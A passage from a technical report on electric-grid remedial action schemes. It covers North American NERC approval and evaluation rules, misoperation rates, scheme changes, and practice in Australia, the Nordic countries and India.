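Another NERC lesson, from November 2023, describes a communications failure. A company had rerouted several circuits away from a microwave path during a planned outage. Its fibre path then failed, interrupting some relay communications and the monitoring and control of several substations. Monitoring and control data were unavailable for eleven and a half hours. NERC does not mention a remedial action scheme, but one that used those two paths for its duplicate channels could have lost both. Rerouting circuits during maintenance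 can put a scheme's nominally separate channels on the same physical path, so the owner should check their actual routes before each planned communications outage.

### How often schemes fail

Any failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. Texas RE's *Regional Criteria For Analysis, Mitigation and Reporting of Transmission and Generation Protection* (2018) lists six kinds of RAS misoperation:

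- failure to operate
- unnecessary operation
- unintended adverse response of the grid
- failure to relieve the problem
- failure to arm automatically
- failure to reset automatically

This list comes from the reliability body for most of Texas and predates PRC-012-2. It includes failures to arm, which a count of trips would miss. But it might leave out the Aeolus scheme, because that scheme had not failed to arm at the setpoint operators had given it.

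No public source appears to give a North American misoperation rate for remedial action schemes (RAS). Texas RE keeps the misoperation reports it receives confidential. A former western standard, PRC-004-WECC-2, required companies to analyse every operation of the major western schemes, but NERC asked FERC to retire it because newer continent-wide standards covered the same work. WECC's *What is Event Analysis?* explains a voluntary process in which companies also analyse events with NERC and the regional bodies. The process has a separate category, 1c, for the failure or misoperation of a RAS.

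Published results from that process are incomplete. WECC reported four categorised events in the last quarter of 2023, none in category 1c. This is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because the process is voluntary, the period was short, and WECC did not report how many times schemes operated. NERC issued more than 50 lessons from October 2018 to March 2024, but only two have a RAS in the title.

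Figures for ordinary protection are much better. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) puts the ratio of misoperations to operations at 4.55%, or about one in 22, the lowest in five years. In the last quarter of 2025, WECC counted 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations, or 4.3%. In the Midwest, the rate was nearly 6% in 2024, according to Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*.

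These rates do not apply directly to remedial action schemes, because ordinary relays respond to different events and their misoperations include unnecessary trips during faults elsewhere. But many schemes use the same kinds of relay, settings and communication channels. The protection figures also exclude component failures that redundancy kept from affecting the protection as a whole. The 1% chance of failure per channel used in the earlier voting examples is therefore not obviously pessimistic.

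An owner can't establish a low failure rate from its own experience. To show with 95% confidence that a scheme fails less than 1% of the time, the owner would need about 300 operations without a failure. At one operation a year, that would take about 300 years. If all 552 North American schemes in the earlier count operated once a year, their combined record could reach 300 operations in about seven months. This record would give only an average across very different designs, but it would be more useful than the present one. NERC could publish annual totals of operations, failures and false trips without identifying any scheme.

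### Sorting the causes

The table sorts causes into design, settings, installation, maintenance, interaction and equipment failure. It counts misoperations of ordinary protection systems in the West in 2024, regrouped from WECC's ten categories. Another 23 misoperations, or 11%, had other or unknown causes.

| Cause | Protection misoperations | Example involving a RAS | Check most likely to find it |
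|---|---|---|---|
| Design, including logic | 16 (7%) | No alarm when detection was disabled, 2017 | Independent review |
| Settings | 88 (41%) | Arming setpoint above the actual flow, 2025 | Comparison with current studies |
| Installation | 17 (8%), with maintenance | Messages blocked by routers in the Salt River trials | Acceptance test |
| Maintenance | Included above | Auxiliary relay in the wrong position, 2017 | Check after the work, and continuous monitoring |
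| Equipment failure | 70 (33%) | None of the major cases | Self-monitoring and periodic tests |
| Interaction | No category | S Line and San Onofre schemes, 2011 | Joint studies of neighbouring schemes |

Some wrong settings are typing errors, but Texas RE also includes settings that engineers issued incorrectly because their model was wrong. A functional test does not reveal these modeling errors. WECC found that misoperations from incorrect settings rose from 55 in 2023 to 88 in 2024, and suggests that unfamiliar digital relays and the loss of experienced staff may have contributed. All the 2024 misoperations that it attributed to settings, logic or design involved digital relays.

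Component failure caused none of the three major disturbances, in 2011, 2017 and 2025, but it is the main thing that PRC-012-2 requires a scheme to withstand. Redundancy is still useful. When a duplicate takes over from a broken part, there is no disturbance to investigate, so published cases over-represent the causes that redundancy cannot stop.

Many failures also have more than one cause, and the cause a company records affects the remedy. The 2017 event involved a maintenance error, but it was also a design failure because one wrong signal could disable part of an armed scheme without alerting anyone. If the company had recorded only the maintenance error, it could have retrained its technicians and closed the case. Retraining makes that mistake less likely, but an alarm would also help if a broken contact or loose wire produced the same false signal.

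## Changes to the grid or the scheme after approval

Approval under PRC-012-2 has no expiry date, but the owner's studies become outdated because they describe the grid in a particular year and a scheme with particular logic and equipment. A developer may build a solar farm beside the plant, or a technician may replace a relay with a newer model. The standard addresses changes to the grid mainly through a periodic evaluation, and it requires new approval for some changes to the scheme but not others.

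### The five-yearly evaluation

Under R4, the Planning Coordinator must determine whether each scheme still deals with the problem it was built for (Part 4.1.1) and still avoids adverse interactions with other schemes and with protection and control systems (Part 4.1.2). It also repeats the tests for unwanted operation and component failure or, if the scheme is designated limited impact, checks that it still qualifies.

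A change to the grid can make a scheme ineffective even if the scheme itself is unchanged. Suppose a 300 MW solar farm connects at the five-unit plant's substation and shares its two lines. The scheme calculates export by adding up the five units' output, so it omits the solar power. With the plant at 800 MW and the solar farm at full output, the lines carry 1,100 MW but the scheme is unarmed. If one line opens, the other must carry 200 MW more than its 900 MW limit. With the plant also at full output, the lines carry 1,800 MW, and the scheme trips two units when it must trip three to keep the remaining line within its limit. A functional test would not reveal this problem. The solar farm's connection study should, but only if the planner models how the scheme measures export.

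NERC excludes the physical equipment from the evaluation, on the grounds that the Reliability Coordinator confirmed it during the first review and functional tests have verified it since. The evaluation is therefore a study of the grid. The planner typically concludes it by confirming the scheme, identifying changes it needs or justifying its retirement. The results go to the owner, the Reliability Coordinator and any other planners whose areas the scheme affects.

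The periodic check is less independent than the first review because the Planning Coordinator may have business ties to the owner. RC West, CAISO's Reliability Coordinator service, partly makes up for this. According to CAISO's *PRC-012 Remedial Action Schemes* (2024), it reviews the evaluation results on the same timetable it uses for new schemes.

Under the same procedure, a "full calendar year" includes the rest of the current year and all of the next. A scheme approved in February 2022 therefore needs no evaluation until 31 December 2027, almost six years later.

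### How load growth makes a trip excessive

When demand grows, an unwanted operation disconnects more load, as in the earlier example of three districts. NERC warns that the larger trip may push equipment elsewhere beyond its rating.

Suppose 500 MW flows into a district. Customers there use 200 MW, and the other 300 MW continues along a line that can carry 550 MW. If the scheme disconnects the district by mistake, distant power stations keep producing, and the outgoing line carries nearly all of the 500 MW, which is within its limit.

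Demand in the district then grows by 7% a year, and the inflow grows by the same number of megawatts. After five years the district uses about 280 MW, so an unwanted operation would put 580 MW on the line. The scheme becomes unacceptable when demand passes 250 MW, a little over three years after approval. An evaluation at five years would find the problem about 20 months after it arose.

The planner could recommend taking some customers off the list so that the scheme again disconnects about 200 MW. The owner would need approval for this because it changes the scheme's action.

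### What counts as a functional modification

NERC calls a change a functional modification, and requires approval before the changed scheme enters service, if it alters any of the following:

- the grid conditions or contingencies that the scheme monitors
- the actions it takes
- its hardware, unless the replacement matches the original functions
- its logic, unless the change only corrects an existing error
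- its level of redundancy

The standard's notes apply this definition to several cases. The CO-11 and IAC-53 in the table are older single-function relays, and the SEL-451 is a programmable digital one.

| Change | Approval needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An IAC-53 replaces a CO-11 | No | In-kind replacement |
| An SEL-451 replaces a CO-11 and performs only the same functions | No | In-kind replacement |
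| An SEL-451 replaces a CO-11 and adds new logic | Yes | New logic |
| Arming level drops from 500 to 450 MW | No | Only a threshold changes |
| Load-shedding trigger rises from 1,000 to 1,100 amperes | No | Only a threshold changes |
| Scheme must monitor three lines instead of two | Yes | New contingencies, inputs and logic |

The last case begins with a change to the grid. At a plant like the two-line plant described earlier, a company taps one line to supply new customers partway along. The tap divides that line into two sections, so the scheme now has to recognise the loss of any of three lines. The tap doesn't require the scheme's owner to apply for anything. If the owner overlooks the tap and doesn't change the scheme, there is no functional modification to review, and the next evaluation or another planning study has to find the gap.

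The exemption for similar hardware is reasonable, since owners need to replace broken relays quickly. But a digital relay has settings and firmware that an older relay lacks, even if it performs the same function. An owner who replaces an older relay with a digital one would be wise to run a functional test afterward, because R8 requires one only at fixed intervals.

The exemption for correcting errors is less clear, because the standard doesn't define "error". If a controller follows its approved logic table but the table is wrong, the owner could call a new table either a correction or a new design. A correction can also introduce a new mistake.

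### Whether a new threshold should need approval

Exempting thresholds makes practical sense. If an evaluation shows that a scheme should arm at 450 MW instead of 500 MW, waiting for approval could leave the grid unprotected between those levels for months. The Jim Bridger controllers also recalculate their arming levels five times a second, so owners couldn't seek approval for every new value.

However, even a small change involves a trade-off. Arming at 450 MW protects the grid at lower flows, but it also keeps the scheme armed for more hours, during which a false signal could trip healthy equipment. Raising a trigger from 1,000 to 1,100 amperes lets the line carry 10% more current before the scheme acts. This is safe only if the line can tolerate the extra current, and PRC-012-2 does not require anyone outside the owner's company to check that it can.

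NERC also sets no limit on the size of the change. An owner could raise an arming level so far that the scheme never armed, which would effectively retire it without a retirement review. PacifiCorp's operators did this temporarily at Aeolus in November 2025, just before the Wyoming disturbance.

The exemption applies only if the new threshold requires no other change to the scheme, which can depend on how the designer wrote the logic. Suppose a permanent change to the grid lowers the five-unit plant's arming level from 900 to 700 MW, so that at full output the scheme must trip three units instead of two. If the controller looks up the number of units in a table, the owner has to rewrite the table, which changes the scheme's actions and requires approval. If it calculates the number from the export minus the arming level, the scheme's new behaviour is the same, but the owner changes only one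 number and can argue that it is just a setting.

WECC's older guideline defined possible modifications more broadly, including changed "transfer levels". Incorrect settings were the largest cause of western protection misoperations in 2024, a good reason for some outside scrutiny.

The present exemption is sound for small corrections but too broad for large ones. A reviewer could instead approve a range, such as 400 to 550 MW for a scheme that arms at 500 MW. The owner could then choose any value within that range after notifying the Reliability Coordinator, but would need approval to go outside it. This approach would suit a scheme with a few thresholds better than a controller that engineers retrain on new data.

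### Correcting a deficiency

If an evaluation, an analysis of a real operation or a functional test reveals a deficiency, the owner has six full calendar months under R6 to submit a corrective action plan, a list of actions with a timetable. R7 requires the owner to carry out the plan, update it when actions or dates change, and tell the Reliability Coordinator about those changes and when the plan is complete.

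The six-month limit applies only to submitting the plan. PRC-012-2 sets no deadline for the repair and does not require the coordinator to approve the timetable. An owner that fails to carry out its plan commits a violation in the most severe class, but an owner that keeps postponing the work may avoid a violation by reporting each new date.

Even if everyone meets the deadlines, nearly a year could pass between notice of a deficiency and permission to use the corrected scheme. Suppose the Planning Coordinator notifies an owner of a deficiency on 10 March 2027. By RC West's count, the plan is due by 30 September. If the remedy is a functional modification and the owner sends its dossier on 10 October, the standard gives the Reliability Coordinator until 29 February 2028 to respond.

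Review times vary. RC West aims to respond within one full calendar month, while SPP tells owners to expect six to nine months for review and working-group approval. WECC's older guideline let owners make urgent modifications before review if they submitted them promptly afterwards, but PRC-012-2 has no such exception.

In the meantime, operators may have to restrict how the grid runs. If the five-unit plant's scheme were unusable, the plant would have to limit its exports to 900 MW. At an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, losing 600 MW of output around the clock would cost the plant $576,000 a day in sales. NERC expects such restrictions to encourage quick repairs. That incentive is weaker when a transmission company owns the scheme but not the plant, because the transmission company doesn't lose the sales.

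Under CAISO's procedure, any restriction stays in place until the owner reports that its plan to correct the deficiency is complete. RC West asks owners to report changes to the plan within five business days. As evidence of completion, it accepts an acknowledgement or affidavit that the owner carried out the plan as documented. A new functional test would be better evidence if the deficiency was in the equipment or logic.

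### Retiring a scheme

Removing a scheme can affect more than the contingency it was built for. Idaho Power's scheme, for example, can signal the Jim Bridger scheme to trip generation, so retiring the Jim Bridger scheme would remove one of the remedies available to Idaho Power's. WECC wants the planning group that reviewed the original studies, or its successor, to evaluate a proposed retirement first. That group is well placed to know why the grid needed the scheme and whether that reason still applies. It may no longer apply once a new line opens. A new line allowed the owner of the Artificial Island scheme in the PJM region to modify it in 2020.

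A more likely problem is that nobody proposes retiring a scheme the grid no longer needs. R4 does not explicitly require the planner to check whether the scheme is still needed, so an unnecessary one could pass every part of the evaluation, and R6 requires a plan only for a deficiency. The scheme could still trip generators or customers by mistake.

WECC's older assessment form included a question for owners about whether each scheme was still necessary. Adding that question to R4 would require little extra work, because the planner could answer it by simulating the original contingency with the scheme disabled.

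Some grid operators limit a scheme's life through planning rules. Levitt and colleagues report that ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, considers a scheme only for a problem it expects to last less than five years. Its regional planning always includes a case without the scheme, to identify upgrades that could replace the scheme. SPP allows some schemes for 30 months while a specific upgrade is under way. Either kind of scheme could enter and leave service before its first R4 evaluation was due, so the initial approval might be the only full review it received.

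### Whether five years is too long

NERC took the five-year maximum from similar requirements in other standards, including those for underfrequency and undervoltage load shedding. It gave no estimate of how quickly conditions change around a scheme.

Critics can argue that new inverter-based generation, such as solar farms and batteries connected through power electronics, and new large data centres may alter power flows within months. Levitt and colleagues recommend remedial action schemes as a way to connect new generators and large loads before network upgrades are ready. If grid operators follow that advice, they will add schemes where the grid is changing fastest. The presentation does not measure how fast flows change, so the case for a particular shorter interval is still unproven.

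A data centre can also affect a scheme in ways that steady load growth does not. Suppose a 500 MW data centre starts operating beside the five-unit plant. At full plant output, the lines would then carry only 1,000 MW, so tripping one unit would be enough if a line opened. The existing scheme would trip two because it counts the plant's whole output as export.

The owner could correct this by measuring the flow on the lines. But some data centres switch to their own backup power when a fault lowers the voltage. If this one did so just as a line opened, the plant would again export 1,500 MW. Tripping one unit would leave 1,200 MW on a line limited to 900 MW. A new evaluation would therefore have to model how the data centre behaves during a fault as well as how much power it uses.

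NERC replies that planners can evaluate a scheme sooner if material changes to the grid could affect it. However, this permission is in the standard's explanatory notes, which don't define "material" or name anyone who must decide.

Planners also study schemes between evaluations. WECC reports that most companies in the west include their schemes in daily outage planning, real-time contingency analysis and longer-term studies. For instance, CAISO's *2026-2027 ISO Reliability Assessment* (2026) lists the existing High Desert Power Project scheme and a planned centralised scheme called Victor among the possible remedies for overloads in part of Southern California Edison's area.

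Such studies can show that a scheme no longer provides enough relief. They are less likely to examine an unwanted operation, and their results depend on whether the model represents the scheme correctly. Before the November 2025 disturbance, SPP ran its simulation with the Aeolus scheme armed, although the scheme was not armed in practice.

Evaluating every scheme every year would take about five times as much work, much of it on schemes where the surrounding grid had hardly changed. Planners could work more efficiently by evaluating a scheme when conditions move outside those they have studied. The owner's dossier already has to describe the study conditions. The Planning Coordinator could record the highest flows, demand and generation the studies covered, and re-evaluate the scheme whenever a measured value exceeded them or a proposed connection would. The five-year limit would still apply.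 Under this approach, the solar farm's application to connect at the five-unit plant would start an evaluation before the farm produced any power.

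## Practice in Australia, the Nordic countries and India

North America requires independent approval, an evaluation every five years and a functional test every six years. Australia instead relies mainly on guidance and on public investigation of incidents. In the Nordic countries, each grid operator is responsible for its own schemes, and the extra capacity they provide can be made available to the electricity market a day before it is used. India requires studies and tests every year.

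### Australian guidelines and a growing number of schemes

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the National Electricity Market, which links Queensland, New South Wales, Victoria, South Australia and Tasmania. AEMO wrote the *Remedial Action Scheme Guidelines* with the network companies that own the transmission lines, as a reference for good practice. The guidelines also summarise the legal duties of AEMO, network companies and other market participants when they specify, design, model, test and review a scheme.

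In 2025 AEMO concluded that the guidelines should become explicit requirements. The June draft of AEMO's *2025 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2025) recommends a project that would settle, among other things:

- when a scheme is the preferred solution and when it is unacceptable
- the largest loss of generation or load that a scheme may cause
- how many schemes there may be, and how complex
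- periodic reviews of each design as the grid changes
- how models represent communication delays, measurement times and breaker opening times
- regular audits that compare the settings in the field with the design

AEMO's *2025 GPSRR Final Consultation Report* (2025) lists no changes to this recommendation among the significant changes between the draft and final versions.

AEMO's list goes further than PRC-012-2 in some ways. The North American standard doesn't limit the size or number of schemes, and it doesn't require audits of settings between functional tests. But AEMO's list doesn't include approval by an independent reviewer, which is central to the North American process.

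AEMO is concerned that schemes are multiplying while the grid around them changes. AEMO operates the grid to withstand any "credible" contingency, usually the loss of one major element. Developers of new power stations increasingly propose schemes for "non-credible" contingencies, such as the loss of two lines at once. AEMO's *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026) gives three recent examples.

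HumeLink is a new 500-kilovolt connection in New South Wales. The initial plan for handling the loss of its lines was a scheme with many inputs that would rapidly disconnect a large amount of generation and load. Later studies indicated that a simpler scheme, or another measure, might be enough.

The second scheme uses the Waratah Super Battery. It monitors power flows on 36 circuits, and the loss of any of the 18 that are normally enabled can trigger it. The battery then injects power while selected generators reduce their output. Testing every loss of one or two of those 18 circuits would require 171 cases, even without varying the power flows or the battery's charge.

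An unwanted operation can also change a battery's output by more than its rating. In 2025 the battery manufacturer Tesla objected to additional control schemes for batteries. AEMO replied that a control fault could swing a battery from its maximum to its minimum output in less than a cycle. If a 500 MW battery went from full discharge to full charge, the grid would lose 500 MW of supply and gain 500 MW of demand, a change of 1,000 MW.

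The third example is a group of schemes proposed for Victoria and South Australia to keep the connections between the two states stable if two circuits trip. AEMO expects the new schemes to need coordinated modelling and testing because the region already has several schemes.

AEMO now considers a scheme most suitable for a risk that is present for much of the year, and only if the scheme is simple and unlikely to operate wrongly or interact with others. For a risk that arises for only a few hours a year, it may be better to declare a "protected event", which lets AEMO limit power flows or buy extra reserves in advance. AEMO has used this approach in South Australia during destructive winds. A protected event restricts the market briefly but adds no equipment that could trip by mistake during the rest of the year.

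In July 2026, a year after the recommendation, AEMO was only starting the programme of work on models, assessment and interactions.

### The separation of 25 August 2018

AEMO's *Final Report* (2019) describes Australia's best-documented case of a scheme making a disturbance worse, in which the mainland grid split into three parts within eight seconds of a single lightning strike.

| Time | Event |
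|---|---|
| 13:11:39 | Lightning hits a tower carrying both circuits between Queensland and New South Wales |
| 13:11:41 | Queensland separates while exporting 870 MW |
| 13:11:46.0 | Load shedding disconnects 81 MW of industrial demand in Tasmania |
| 13:11:46.8 | The EAPT scheme separates South Australia from Victoria |
| 13:11:47.6 | Load shedding disconnects 282 MW at the Portland aluminium smelter in Victoria |
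| 13:11:47.8 | Load shedding disconnects 622 MW at the Tomago smelter in New South Wales |
| 13:11:48 | Load shedding disconnects about 93 MW of other demand in New South Wales |

The strike caused a fault on one of the three conductors of each circuit, and relays opened those two conductors. The remaining four could not keep the two regions synchronised. Equipment at the New South Wales end reclosed the open conductors about a second later. The equipment at the Queensland end first checked whether the two sides were still synchronised, and left the conductors open because they were not. Relays then disconnected both circuits completely.

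The loss of Queensland's exports left the other regions short of power, and their frequency fell. Generators in South Australia correctly responded by raising their output, which sent more power to Victoria but also triggered the Emergency APD Portland Tripping (EAPT) scheme at the Heywood substation in south-western Victoria.

Heywood connects the lines from South Australia, the 500-kilovolt lines from Moorabool in the east, and the Portland smelter. If the Moorabool lines tripped, the smelter would stay connected to South Australia alone. That afternoon, South Australia's large power stations were producing about 1,030 MW and would have had to supply about 500 MW of smelter load. The EAPT scheme exists to prevent this by separating South Australia from the smelter.

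The scheme infers the loss of the Moorabool lines from measurements at Heywood. It operates when all three of these conditions occur together:

1. The flow from Moorabool towards Heywood suddenly drops by more than 280 MW.
2. The flow from South Australia through Heywood's transformers suddenly rises by more than 200 MW.
3. Frequency on either line from South Australia is below 49.7 hertz.

A second set of conditions combines the same drop in flow with very low voltage lasting more than 400 milliseconds.

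Requiring three conditions is a weaker safeguard against unwanted operation than it appears, because the first two are closely linked. A smelter's demand is nearly constant over a few seconds, so if South Australia sends 280 MW more to Heywood, about 280 MW less has to come from Moorabool, even with every line in service. The third condition was true because Queensland's separation had lowered frequency across all the connected regions. One distant event therefore produced all three signals, so their agreement was weak evidence, as it is when identical controllers share a software error.

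Two further checks could have distinguished the 25 August event from a genuine separation. The first is to compare frequency at Heywood with frequency in the rest of Victoria, since the two would have diverged if the Moorabool lines had tripped. On 25 August, South Australia's frequency stayed close to that of Victoria and New South Wales until the scheme acted. The second is to check the position of the breakers on the Moorabool lines. Either check would need a signal from another substation, and losing that signal might stop the scheme from acting in a genuine separation.

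### How much the scheme contributed

South Australia was sending about 170 MW to Victoria before the strike. The scheme acts only after an increase of more than 200 MW, so the flow must have reached at least about 370 MW. Opening the connection removed that supply when Victoria and New South Wales most needed it. Their frequency fell below 49 hertz, and underfrequency load shedding cut off 997 MW of demand. South Australia then had too much generation, and its frequency rose.

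The scheme was one cause, but AEMO put most emphasis on weak primary frequency control, the automatic response by which generators adjust their output within seconds. When Queensland separated in 2008, the other regions lost 1,091 MW of imports, more than in 2018, yet frequency fell only to 49.55 hertz, no other region separated, and nobody lost supply. In 2018 many generators either didn't respond or responded only to larger changes in frequency. If more generators in Victoria and New South Wales had responded, South Australia would have sent less extra power, and the flow might not have reached the trigger.

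AEMO found that the EAPT scheme worked as designed but that its designers had not provided for this event. Of the four questions in the North American requirement R5, the scheme would pass only the second, whether it responded as designed. Its trigger was inappropriate because the Moorabool lines had not tripped. There was no problem for it to correct, and its operation deprived Victoria of supply. A functional test would not have revealed this gap in the design.

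### What changed after the separation

The owners of the Queensland connection quickly changed its reclosing logic so that it recloses sooner, without first checking for synchronism. When lightning is near, AEMO limits the flow from Queensland to 850 MW, the highest level at which the new logic should keep the two regions connected.

AEMO also undertook to review the EAPT scheme immediately and identify improvements by July 2019, so that similar conditions would not trigger it again. A wider review, due by early 2020, would check whether the other schemes on connections between regions still suited the changing grid and worked together properly. The incident report was published in January 2019, before either deadline, so it contains no new settings for the EAPT scheme.

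These reviews followed a failure. A periodic evaluation like the North American one might have come earlier, but it would have found the problem only if planners had simulated the loss of Queensland and then checked a scheme more than 1,000 kilometres away, which the scheme's stated purpose gave them little reason to do. It would have been better to start by listing every event that could produce the three signals, and then ask which of them called for a separation.

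### Nordic schemes and the operators that use them

EU rules make each transmission system operator responsible for designing, preparing and activating its own remedial actions. An operator that uses a special protection scheme must also consider the effects of a malfunction when designing it, verify that it is about as reliable as the main protection of its lines, and coordinate settings with affected neighbours. These duties are broad and do not prescribe a fixed test, such as the failure of a single component. The same company often plans, owns, operates and assesses the scheme.

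For *Nordic perspective on System Integrity Protection Schemes in relation to capacity allocation* (2025), Malmer, Rolander and colleagues surveyed the five national operators and two Swedish regional grid owners, and interviewed some of their staff.

| Operator | Estimated number of schemes |
|---|---|
| Statnett (Norway) | More than 100 |
| Svenska kraftnät (Sweden) | 10–100 |
| Energinet (Denmark) | 10–100 |
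| Landsnet (Iceland) | 10–100 |
| Fingrid (Finland) | Fewer than 10 |
| E.ON (regional, Sweden) | Fewer than 10 |
| Vattenfall (regional, Sweden) | Fewer than 10 |

These figures are not directly comparable with North American counts. The survey covers the wider category of system integrity protection schemes, and counts all the equipment that deals with one critical condition as a single scheme.

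Most of Norway's schemes disconnect generation or load, or reconfigure the network, to prevent overloads on particular lines. Sweden uses them mainly to connect more generation than the grid could otherwise accept. Swedish schemes are the most varied, with 17 combinations of problem and remedy. Many of these deal with voltage, which is hard to support in southern Sweden. Fingrid said its work on such schemes had only begun.

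### How schemes enter tradable capacity

The European day-ahead market divides the grid into bidding zones. Each day, an algorithm matches offers to buy and sell power for every hour of the next day, within limits that the grid operators supply. Until October 2024, the Nordic operators set one limit in each direction on every border between zones. This worked poorly in a meshed grid because power traded between two zones also flows through others. They now use a "flow-based" method, which sets limits for individual lines, transformers and groups of lines.

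For each of these elements, Malmer and colleagues give the capacity available to the market as

RAM = F_max − F_RM − F_0 + F_RA + AMR − F_AAC − IVA.

F_max is the highest allowed flow, F_RM is a reliability margin, and F_0 is the flow if no zone were a net importer or exporter. F_RA is the increase that remedial actions make possible. The last three terms keep the result positive, reserve room for frequency control, and correct for outages or bad data.

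Suppose a line may carry 1,000 MW, the margin is 50 MW, F_0 is 200 MW and the last three terms are zero. Without remedial actions, the market can use 750 MW. If a scheme will trip generation after a contingency, the operator might add 250 MW, which raises the total to 1,000 MW. If each megawatt exported from a zone puts 0.4 MW on this line and trade elsewhere stays the same, the extra 250 MW raises the zone's maximum export by 625 MW, from 1,875 MW to 2,500 MW.

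The operators calculate these limits from a forecast made two days ahead, and the market commits buyers and sellers the day before delivery. If part of the 250 MW comes from an automatic scheme, that scheme must be working and armed in the hour of delivery. If its communication channel fails that morning, the agreed trades may put 250 MW too much on the line. The operator must then pay generators to change their output, arrange trades in the opposite direction, or run the line without adequate protection. The formula adds F_RA in full and has no separate term for the chance that a scheme will fail.

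Market data show what this extra capacity is worth. The algorithm gives each limiting element a shadow price, the value of one more megawatt of capacity on it. Between 17:00 and 18:00 on 6 November 2024, remedial actions added 250 MW to an element in northern Norway with a shadow price of €29.30 per megawatt, which gives a value of about €7,300 for the hour. This is a minimum, because without the 250 MW, capacity would be scarcer and the shadow price almost certainly higher.

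For November and December 2024 together, the same method gives at least €11.5 million across the Nordic countries, with at least €10 million from Statnett's remedial actions. These figures can't be treated as the value of automatic schemes, because the published data don't show which kind of action provided the capacity. Operators may also have included some remedial actions in F_max, where they can't be identified. The figures also don't subtract the cost of building schemes or the damage they might do.

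In the same hour in November, the two elements with the highest shadow prices were in Sweden, at €1,513 and €1,019 per megawatt, and remedial actions added no capacity to either. Another 250 MW on the first would have been worth at most about €378,000, because each added megawatt reduces the value of the next. That is a strong incentive to build a scheme if one is technically possible.

Remedial action schemes may not be able to add capacity on every line. The market algorithm uses a simplified power-flow model and expresses every limit in megawatts, so operators have to calculate voltage and stability limits in separate simulations. In the most expensive Nordic hour of 2024, the second tightest limit was 7,494 MW, on the corridor from northern to southern Sweden. Malmer and colleagues think that voltage or stability probably set this limit. Adding capacity there would require a scheme that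 acts fast enough to keep the grid stable, and studies to support it.

The researchers recommend common terms across Europe that define these schemes as automatic remedial actions that operate after a disturbance. They also want further research into how operators calculate voltage and stability limits, and whether the schemes could relax them. Their proposals do not cover approval or testing. It would also be useful for operators to publish how much of F_RA depends on automatic schemes, and how often those schemes were unavailable after the market had sold the capacity.

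### Yearly studies and mock tests in India

India's current grid code, issued by the Central Electricity Regulatory Commission in 2023, requires power-flow and dynamic studies and mock testing of each "system protection scheme" in operation at least once a year. The regional or national load despatch centre (the control centre that runs the grid) must carry these out in consultation with the regional power committee, which brings together the grid's users and operators, and report any shortcomings to that committee.

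A mock test, like a North American functional test, simulates the event that should trigger a scheme and checks the response. Testing every year rather than every six years can reveal hidden faults much sooner, but only in the parts of the scheme that the test exercises.

The Indian rule sensibly combines the yearly test with a yearly study, because a test alone cannot show whether the scheme's logic still suits the grid. In North America, the two run on separate cycles under different organisations. Indian engineers, however, must repeat the work even where little has changed, which may encourage them to reuse last year's cases.

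The code also requires duplicate input measurements and communication paths. After a scheme operates, its users have three days to submit a detailed report, while North American owners have 120 days to complete their analysis. In three days, users can collect recordings and check whether the right breakers opened, but they would struggle to work out whether the action harmed a distant part of the grid.

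### Comparison with North America

| | North America | Australia | Nordic countries | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews a scheme | Reliability Coordinator, which must approve it | AEMO and network companies share duties | The operator that uses it | Load despatch centre, with the regional committee |
| What must be studied | Effectiveness, interactions and wrong operation | Guidelines cover modelling; AEMO plans explicit criteria | Effects of incorrect functioning | Power flow and dynamic behaviour |
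| How failure is treated | Grid must withstand one failed component, except for limited impact schemes | AEMO investigates major incidents; explicit criteria planned | Reliability comparable to main line protection | Duplicate measurements and communication paths |
| How often it is tested | Every six or twelve years | AEMO has proposed regular settings audits | Each operator decides | At least yearly |
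| What becomes public | Some inquiries, and lessons that often omit company names | Detailed incident reports and a yearly risk review | Hourly capacity added by remedial actions | Test reports go to regional committees |

Grid structure explains much of why countries differ in how many schemes they have and what those schemes do. Norway has more than ten times as many as Finland, although both belong to the same market and calculate capacity in the same way. Malmer and colleagues suggest that Norway's weaker and more decentralised grid benefits more from them. In Australia, a few long lines connect whole regions, so one damaged tower can split the market. That makes schemes for multiple losses attractive, but it also means an unwanted operation can cut off an entire state.

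Test intervals differ because regulators differ in how much testing they are willing to require. Relays can develop hidden faults on any grid, and the layout of the North American network does not make a six-year interval better there than a one-year interval.

What outsiders can learn also depends on regulation. The National Electricity Rules require AEMO to report on major incidents, and its 2018 investigation gives the EAPT scheme's exact trigger settings, so outside engineers can check why the scheme operated. NERC's account of the 2017 failure in the north-east doesn't name the company. The Nordic data show how much capacity the market gained from remedial actions each hour, but not whether the schemes behind that capacity were working.

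Who can independently review a scheme depends partly on how the industry is organised. In North America, a Reliability Coordinator separate from the many grid owners reviews their schemes. A Nordic national operator owns and runs the main grid, so an outside reviewer would have to come from a neighbouring operator, a regulator or a regional body. Neighbouring operators already have to coordinate settings when a scheme affects them, and could review each other's designs without a new institution. But they also gain from the extra trade that schemes allow, so they would have a stake in the outcome.

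## Schemes in place of new transmission lines

When a grid runs short of capacity, its owner can build another line or install a scheme and load the existing lines more heavily. In June 2026, Levitt and colleagues argued to FERC staff that schemes would let new power stations and large customers, such as data centres, connect sooner and more cheaply. Their presentation comes from the consultancy Brattle, with one contributor from Elevate Energy. Two months earlier, Levitt had testified before FERC for Eolian, an energy company with a stake in how data centres connect, so the grid operators' own documents are a useful check on the argument.

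### A 1,000 MW customer on two lines

In the presentation's main example, two lines that can each carry 500 MW supply a customer that uses 1,000 MW. If one line trips, the other must carry twice its limit.

The conventional remedy is to build a third 500 MW line. Each line then normally carries 333 MW, and if one trips, the other two carry 500 MW each. With a scheme, the utility can instead run just two lines at 500 MW each and disconnect 500 MW of the customer's load as soon as either trips.

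This version does not account for maintenance. When one of the two lines is out for repair, the customer can draw at most 500 MW, perhaps for weeks. Levitt and colleagues therefore give a second version, in which the customer must keep its full supply during maintenance and the grid must also withstand the loss of another line.

| Design | Lines | Load cut during maintenance | Further cut if another line trips |
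|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4 | None | None |
| Flexible customer, no scheme | 3 | 500 MW throughout | None |
| Scheme armed during maintenance | 3 | None | 500 MW at once |

Suppose the maintenance takes three weeks. Without a scheme, the flexible customer gives up 500 MW for 504 hours, or 252,000 megawatt-hours (MWh), even if nothing else fails. With a scheme, the customer loses power only if one of the two remaining lines trips. If each line trips once a year on average and takes ten hours to repair, the expected loss is about 575 MWh.

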